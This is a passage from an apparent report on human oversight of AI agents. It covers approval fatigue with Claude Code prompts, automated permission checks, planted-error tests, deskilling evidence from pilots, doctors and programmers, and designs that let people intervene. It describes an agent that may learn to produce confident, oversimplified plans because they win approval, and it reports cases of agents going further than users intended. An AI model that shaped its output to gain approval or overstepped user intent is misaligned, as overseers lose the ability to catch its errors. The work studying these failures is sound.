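Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to critical judgement, arguing that people who use an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and so become worse at both. They then approve things more quickly. If developers count those approvals as successes when they train or evaluate the agent, it may come to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which makes good oversight even harder.

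Mitchell and colleagues present the last step only as a possibility, but it points to a problem with using approval to measure quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Developers who interpret repeated approval as growing trust could give agents more freedom than their users want.

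The Claude Code figures offer limited support for the rest of the argument. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is consistent with users' attention wearing down, but it might recover after a night's sleep. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, or equally that the agent improved and made fewer requests worth refusing.

Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Using an agent involves authorising actions, not just evaluating results. People already report trouble staying attentive, and one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time, and that some improvements, such as better reasoning, make certain failures worse. If people do adapt, these effects will fade,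 and designers who treat today's findings as permanent will be working on a temporary problem.

The reports show that people struggle now but not that they will keep struggling, and a study of essay writing is weak evidence about oversight. The speed at which new models arrive is a better reason to expect continued trouble. A user who has learned where one model goes wrong may look in the wrong places when using the next one. More capable models may also fail less often, which is good in itself but makes the remaining failures harder to notice.

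Many users have adapted by arranging to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

### Fewer prompts, better checks and planted errors

One remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking someone who is getting tired about everything can be less safe than asking selectively, because every prompt uses up some attention. Judging by Anthropic's figures, however, preventing tiredness would probably not be enough. People who stayed as alert as the early testers would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

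Asking selectively also makes dangerous commands more common among the remaining prompts, which may be the larger benefit. In the example of 50,000 prompts, suppose a filter lets 99% of the harmless commands run without asking but still asks about 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. The developers now see about 545 prompts a year, and one in twelve is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Reading each for 30 seconds takes under five hours. Five dangerous commands run unseen, but the developers need to catch only seven of the other 45 to do as well as before. People in laboratory studies detect more signals when signals are common, which gives some reason to expect that the developers would catch more than seven.

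This depends on a good filter. Users can write their own rules, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research warning that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, the clerk's rule for differences under €1,000 was sensible until a delivery went to a site that keeps its records on paper.

Another approach is to give people tools for checking the agent when they choose to. The clerk might have a button that opens the delivery note beside the proposed payment. This takes little time when nothing seems wrong, but people have to know when to check and what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected its output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they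 had. The number of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed the same.

Giving people more material to check does not solve the problem of missed rare failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long display of an agent's steps. A tool that shows people one useful thing to check, such as a list of delivery sites whose records the agent did not search, would probably help more than a button that opens the full log.

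Activity is a poor measure of attention in cars too, because a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, much as a developer can click "approve" without paying attention. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) examined seven systems on sale around 2017 that steered and controlled speed but needed a driver to supervise them. The makers judged drivers' engagement mostly from the steering, for instance by sensing hands on the wheel, and only one used a camera to watch the driver.

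Employers can also plant errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports this idea, since people caught more failures when the automation regularly became less reliable for a while. Planted errors could also remind people that the agent can fail, without making it less reliable. In the example, planting one dangerous-looking command per 100 prompts would add 500 a year, so developers would see such commands about eleven times as often. The planted commands would not need to run.

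Regular tests with planted errors would provide evidence that ordinary records lack. A developer who has approved 10,000 harmless commands without incident may be checking them carefully or not reading them at all, but one who misses 17 of 20 planted harmful commands is clearly not providing much protection. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command only to measure people's performance, so it does not show whether regular tests would improve it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. People might also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

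### What control remains when a machine does the approving?

Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping people attentive while they supervise automation. Fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended avoiding the supervising role altogether, while around 70% or more recommended supporting people's thinking or making better use of information about the task and its surroundings. These percentages don't measure how well the approaches work.

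Anthropic has moved most approvals in Claude Code to an automated check, in which a second model blocks risky actions and allows the rest. What control does this leave the user?

Users' formal control changes little, since they can return to manual prompts, set rules about what the agent may never do, and inspect the finished work. But they no longer see each action before it happens, so for most actions they can notice a problem only afterwards. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that an automated reviewer was often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users might have little or no control over the reviewer.

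Users gave up very little protection on the planted commands by relying on the automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

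The check is worse at judging what users meant, which users are better placed to judge themselves. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work need not include permission to overwrite its history. Similarly, the clerk's rule about settling small differences may cover the payment of €4,000, but the clerk probably never meant it to let the agent mark the supplier as one that overbills.

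If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge actions in an unusual situation after a long stretch of not judging any, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. But these prompts should be easier to take seriously, because they are rare and follow repeated signs of trouble. The testers in Anthropic's experiment answered a steady run of mostly harmless requests, so their 13.6% figure is a poor guide to how users would do here.

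Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. These reviewers will know that a mistake could do serious damage, and they will have fewer decisions to make. But they may know less about what the agent has been doing, since they no longer approve its routine work.

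## What happens to people's own skills when AI does the work?

People need skills of their own to judge an AI agent's work, or to do the job when the agent fails. Bainbridge feared that operators would lose these skills through lack of practice and that their successors would never gain them. Experiments with pilots, doctors, programmers and school students now offer some evidence on both points.

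### Three effects and how to tell them apart

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. A clerk who reconciled invoices by hand for ten years, then left the work to an agent for two, may have lost the skill. A clerk who joined last month and has only approved the agent's answers never had it. A third clerk may still be able to reconcile an invoice but skim the papers whenever the agent is running. All three could miss the 20 chairs at the second site. Practice might help the first clerk and teaching might help the second, but the third needs neither because they still have the skill.

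To detect deskilling, researchers have to test how well people perform without the tool, both before they adopt it and after they have used it for a while. They also need a comparison group that never adopts it, since performance can change over time for other reasons. To find out whether a tool stops people from learning, they can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it, then test everyone without it.

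A drop in performance is temporary if people do worse while they have the AI tool, or expect to have it, and recover once it is gone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mammography experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support.

Records of how people use AI at work can't replace these tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data covers many people but mostly shows them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. An expert and a beginner may send an AI the same request and accept the same code, and the log would not show which one understood it.

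### What pilots keep and what they lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their thinking skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

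Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the flying. Casner and colleagues asked 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, to fly a simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make.

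Navigation was much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons early in their careers, but none still practised it. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the flight computer normally does for them.

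Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. In all but one case across three failures, the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

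The study by Casner and colleagues is good evidence that experienced pilots can be weak at diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that automation caused the weakness. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. Three of the 16 pilots did not report much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at interpreting them.

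The pilots whose thoughts strayed more from the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation does. That is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might do badly on such tests even if they hadn't spent years using automation.

### Air France 447

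On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The captain was resting, so two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The probes recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

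People often cite the crash as an example of pilots losing their skills to automation, but the BEA's report also suggests that the copilots had never fully learned some of the skills they needed. They had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. The autopilot normally flew the plane there, so they would have had little chance to learn on the job.

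The stall warning also misled them. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped once the measured speed was too low for the computer to treat as valid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Even a pilot in full practice might have found this confusing. Fourteen of the 16 pilots in Casner's simulator lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although only five added thrust. They knew they were taking part in an experiment, so they were probably much less startled than the crew.

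### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval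 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection is that different patients came in the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but its median age was three years lower, which should have reduced it. They adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences probably remain, and adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

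Another result from the study gives reason for doubt. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed earlier without it. Their skills may have declined so far that AI could not make up for it, but a change in patients or workload seems at least as likely, and would lower later detection rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

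Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
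|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so the Norwegian result makes a drop of that size unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

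The Norwegian study also has gaps. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The study also left out small polyps, although many of the extra polyps found with AI are very small adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods.

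*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time, but this is the longest follow-up of the three and it found no sign of deskilling.

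Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who get used to waiting for AI to mark a spot may carry that habit into the next day's examinations, then lose it once they stop using AI altogether. If so, the Polish study measured a temporary drop. However, Okumura's doctors also kept using AI in some rooms and did not get worse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. One study is not enough to conclude that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills.

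### Learning to program with an assistant

The evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

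The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second task, so that group learned more even though it completed less. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

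Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
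| Began with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what the group without AI scored. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the subject, and might have done well anyway. The scores are also very rough, because each row has only two to seven people.

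The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasts. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and only answered when someone wrote to it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because composing a question makes people think about the task. Their prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Answers or hints

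All the AI users in the Trio experiment had the same chat window, so the interface can't explain the differences between them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the interface itself in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They gave high-school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers, while GPT Tutor gave hints instead and drew on material from teachers. A third group had only textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions.

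Students' practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base, which gave answers, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with books alone. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. With GPT Tutor, most of this harm disappeared. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

This comparison is the most direct evidence that the form of an interface affects what people learn, since both versions used the same underlying model. It does not isolate the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material, which could have made its help more accurate. It also does not show that a tutor-like AI teaches better than a textbook. The large improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam, so a school or employer that judged learning by AI-assisted work would badly overestimate it.

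*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports similar results from other experiments. In controlled studies, people repeatedly performed better with AI, but their unaided performance afterwards was either unchanged or worse. The paper also reports that the outcome depends heavily on how the interaction works. The cases with no change are evidence against the claim that AI always harms learning.

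### What people report about their own skills

Surveys can include people who have used AI for longer than an experiment lasts. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many had taken on work outside their specialism. One backend engineer, for example, had built a complex user interface. Some worried that they were losing the deeper knowledge they needed to write and criticise code. One said that when producing output is so easy, it gets harder to take the time to learn something.

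The programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they read documentation less often when they used AI, and learned fewer programming languages or learned them more superficially. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about business rules and system design. This may be a better use of everyone's time, but senior colleagues have fewer chances to notice what a junior hasn't understood.

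These reports are weaker evidence than a test because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. Anthropic mentions a study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. People who have read about deskilling may also expect to find it in themselves. Still, the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment rated their own learning lower than the others did, so such impressions have some value.

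### Practising without the machine

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals keep doctors in practice by scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. They also recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately. This seems useful whether or not AI causes deskilling, because a good score for doctor and AI together could hide a decline in the doctor's own performance.

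There is little evidence yet that scheduled practice without AI preserves skills, and the colonoscopy studies can't show whether it does. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without it, which is far more practice than most employers would schedule. If their skills did decline, working without AI every few days was not enough to prevent it. Otherwise, the study gives no reason to schedule practice. Three of the study's researchers, replying to van de Sande and colleagues, call for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real and, if so, how to reduce it.

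The kind of practice matters too. Many of Casner's pilots sometimes flew by hand while following the flight director, but Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps instrument scanning sharp, since the display still shows the pilot what to do. Seven of the 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one. The researchers recommend practising thinking skills more often than hand-flying, possibly on computer-based simulators, which are much cheaper than flying.

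Office staff could practise on real work. Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 disputes a year and the clerk works out every twentieth one before seeing the agent's answer. At half an hour each, this takes ten hours a year. It keeps the clerk familiar with delivery notes and second sites, and every disagreement reveals a mistake by either the clerk or the agent. The clerk has to decide first because checking a finished answer is easier than working one out.

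People may not follow a rule to work without AI. In the first of two pilot studies for the Trio experiment, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a warning. An employer who wants people to practice without AI may have to switch it off.

For people who are still learning, changing the interface could help more than setting aside time for practice. Anthropic mentions that Claude Code and ChatGPT have learning modes meant to build understanding. GPT Tutor's results suggest such modes could help, but only if people turn them on. Someone with a deadline may well prefer the answer, and a professional who already knows the subject would find hints a waste of time. A company could make hints the default for trainees and give answers to everyone else.

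### Which skills does oversight still need?

People have given up many skills to machines without regret, and it would be odd to preserve them all. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy with calculators and autopilots. They call what happened in Poland "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to something else. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image might expose more of the bowel wall or judge more carefully which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is unavailable, working poorly or misleading.

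One way to decide which skills people can safely lose is to ask whether they could detect a mistake without them. A programmer can forget the exact syntax of a command, because the computer rejects code with bad syntax. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because syntax errors are easy to correct with an AI or a web search. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which a person needs to recognise code that runs but does the wrong thing. Similarly, the clerk can forget how to enter a payment in the accounts, but has to know how each site records its deliveries, because the digital file doesn't show that a paper note exists.

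How quickly a skill is needed also matters. A pilot whose autopilot switches off has no time to look anything up, so even a rarely used skill has to be ready. The clerk has days to relearn a forgotten procedure or ask a colleague who remembers it. An organisation can therefore let most staff lose some skills as long as a few people keep them and the others can reach those people in time.

People may acquire judgement by doing the work they would like to hand over. The programmers without AI probably became better at debugging by making their own mistakes. One engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior might propose, and it took experience to see the problem. Programmers who use AI break problems into parts themselves less often, but nobody yet knows whether they need that skill to direct an AI well, a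 question *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* leaves open.

A second AI could do some of the checking instead. Claude Code's automated check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did, which suggests people don't need to stay expert at spotting those. But the check was weaker at judging what the user had agreed to. If that remains true of better models, an overseer's most valuable knowledge may be of their own aims and workplace, which the AI often can't look up. A clerk with very little technical skill who knew that the caretaker signs for deliveries on paper would still have stopped the wrong refusal. Clerks usually learn such things by handling disputes and phoning people, and an agent that settles every dispute overnight gives them less reason to do either.

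## What must an interface provide for a person to step in before harm is done?

To prevent harm, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If these steps take longer than the harm takes to occur, the person has formal control but no effective control, however attentive or skilled they are.

### The time budget

Suppose a partly automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) when a broken-down lorry comes into view 180 metres ahead, and the car's software does not recognise it. The car needs 60 metres to stop when braking hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared, so the driver has four seconds, or 120 metres, to start braking. A driver might need 1.5 seconds to notice the lorry, one second to understand that the car isn't slowing down, half a second to decide what to do and half a second to reach the brake. That adds up to 3.5 seconds,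 and the car stops 15 metres short of the lorry. If the driver is reading a message and notices the lorry one second later, the car hits it at 54 km/h.

A collision can't be undone, so the driver has to step in before it happens. An alarm would help the driver notice the lorry sooner, but the software can't sound one for a lorry it hasn't recognised. Driving more slowly, at 72 km/h, would give the driver 7.7 seconds before the last moment to brake, instead of four.

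An agent that handles files may leave its user almost no time to step in, but many of its actions can be made reversible. Suppose an agent clearing disk space mistakes a folder of signed contracts for duplicates and deletes it in two seconds. Its user checks the log every ten minutes, needs two minutes to understand what happened, and takes another minute to decide and respond. In the worst case, the user responds 13 minutes after the deletion.

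| Design | Time until the loss is permanent | Time the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once, with a stop button | 2 seconds | up to 13 minutes |
| Waits 15 minutes before deleting | 15 minutes | up to 13 minutes |
| Waits 15 minutes and shows which files will go | 15 minutes | up to 11.5 minutes |
| Moves files to a bin for 30 days | 30 days | up to 13 minutes |

The stop button is useless here. The delay barely works, and it fails if the user is away at lunch. The preview helps the user understand the problem a minute and a half sooner, but only if they look at it. The bin gives the user by far the most time to step in, as long as the agent can't empty it. Even then, restoring the folder doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as a colleague telling a client that no contract exists.

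An approval prompt shows a person what the agent plans to do and waits for an answer. This gives people time to review the action, but doesn't ensure that they pay attention. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command that was displayed to them. A sandbox instead isolates the agent's tools so that a mistake can't spread. Anthropic describes this as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

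### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control after a critical event or a signal from the car. The cars had at least Level 2 automation on the scale set by SAE, an engineering society. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals.

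*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that drivers took over sooner on average when the situation was more urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. Requests that used sound or vibration also led to faster takeovers than purely visual requests or no request.

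Average times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a car that allowed only the average time would warn many drivers too late. In the meta-analysis, times also varied more in conditions with a longer average. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers, warn in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions come from these outliers.

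Drivers can take over quickly but badly. A driver with two seconds may grab the wheel without checking the next lane, while a driver with ten may look around first. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of this research, Liang et al. (2025) credit the 2019 meta-analysis with finding that drivers who have more time take over more slowly but better. However, Martens and Zhang state that the meta-analysis investigated takeover time and not quality, so the claim that these drivers take over better needs support from other studies.

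Much of this research concerns cars that prompt the driver to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines silent failures, when the software in a Level 2 car misjudges a hazard and so gives no prompt. It cites an experiment in which the car silently stopped keeping its lane. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more often. Another study found that drivers braked later and took over less well after silent failures than in ordinary manual driving.

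*When Context Dominates* (2026) reports that adapting alerts to the driver's mental state has improved takeovers, but a car can't alert the driver to a failure it doesn't detect. A continuous display is more likely to help with these silent failures. In one study that *From Awareness to Intent* cites, projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to them, presumably because drivers could see that the path led straight through the hazard.

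The invoice agent's mistake is also a silent failure, because the agent gives the clerk no warning. An interface that alerts people only when the agent registers uncertainty would not help, since the agent registers none about the €4,000.

### Stopping, correcting, overriding and reversing

People can intervene in several ways, and each requires something different from them and from the interface. In the invoice dispute, the clerk could:

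- stop the agent before it sends the letter, which leaves the dispute unsettled;
- correct it by adding the caretaker's paper delivery note to the file and letting it work out the sum again;
- override it by paying €4,800 whatever it recommends;
- reverse what it has done, by paying the missing €800, withdrawing the refusal and removing the note that the supplier overbills.

Stopping an agent requires less understanding than other ways of stepping in. A good stop button lets a person act on a vague suspicion, without first taking the time to find out what is wrong. But stopping can also do harm if it leaves a job half finished. If an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system, stopping it there may do more damage than letting it finish or having it undo the move.

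To correct an agent, a person has to know what it got wrong. To override it, they need to know the right answer or be able to do the job themselves, so losing those skills makes overriding harder. They can reverse an action after it happens, but only for a limited time, and some effects can't be reversed.

### Intervenability

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that most systems give people too few options between letting the machine run and shutting it down. The paper develops an idea that Schmidt and Herrmann published in 2017. An intervention here is a temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system goes back to normal.

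Herrmann gives the example of the emergency brake assistant in lorries. It sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant briefly and signalled when it was on again would avoid this.

Herrmann sets seven conditions for the interface:

- People can easily get the information they need to decide whether and how to intervene, and what the effects might be, without having to remember the system's earlier state.
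- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control of what.
- The controls are as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop.
- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary.
- The system records interventions and their effects so that people can review them later.
- People can choose between different kinds of intervention, as far as these suit the work.
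- They can intervene separately in what the system senses, what it decides and what it does.

Interventions fall into six levels of mental effort. The easiest is pausing the system or rejecting a decision. The next is taking over or changing the decision by hand, followed by changing the data or rules behind it. The hardest levels involve experimenting, setting rules for future cases, and handling several processes that affect each other.

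The conditions are sensible, but nobody has tested them as a set. Herrmann acknowledges that no complete interface of this kind exists, that no empirical studies have derived such requirements, and that the problems are hard to stage in a laboratory because they are exceptional. The conditions could also conflict. A driver with four seconds left needs one obvious control, because a menu of six options would use up the time. For someone overseeing an office agent, the full range of options seems more useful.

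Returning to normal automatically is riskier for an agent than for a brake assistant. If the user pauses the file-clearing agent and is called away, and the agent resumes after ten minutes, it will delete the contracts. It would be safer for the agent to keep the deletion on hold until someone has dealt with it, even if it carries on with other work.

Herrmann also distinguishes intervening from reconfiguring, which changes the system permanently. If the clerk has to add a paper delivery note every month, the company should change how the agent looks for deliveries. It could notice this pattern from records of past interventions. A clerk may not dare to reject the agent's answer unless the employer supports people who do, and no interface can guarantee that support.

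### How users interrupt AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

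Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to save attention. But part of the increase may arise because users who have switched off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks.

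In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. The data do not show how many of these interruptions came in time, or how many errors users let pass without interrupting.

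The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions mean the user doesn't have to notice the problem first, but they help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, which it doesn't in a silent failure.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that figure is typical, an agent that takes 500 actions would need to pause only about four times to let a person check every irreversible one. This would give people time where they need it most, with few interruptions. However, Claude classified the actions with little information about the systems around them, and a series of reversible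 changes can still add up to something very hard to undo.

When Anthropic collected these data, users had to choose to give up manual approval. The automated check is now the default on several plans, and Anthropic notes that it lets the agent work longer on its own. New users may therefore have to rely on interrupting the agent before they have the experience to know when to interrupt.

### Watching an agent on deceptive web pages

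Some agents let the user watch them work and step in at any time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protects people from dark patterns, web designs that trick or pressure users, such as pre-ticked boxes. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it run to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

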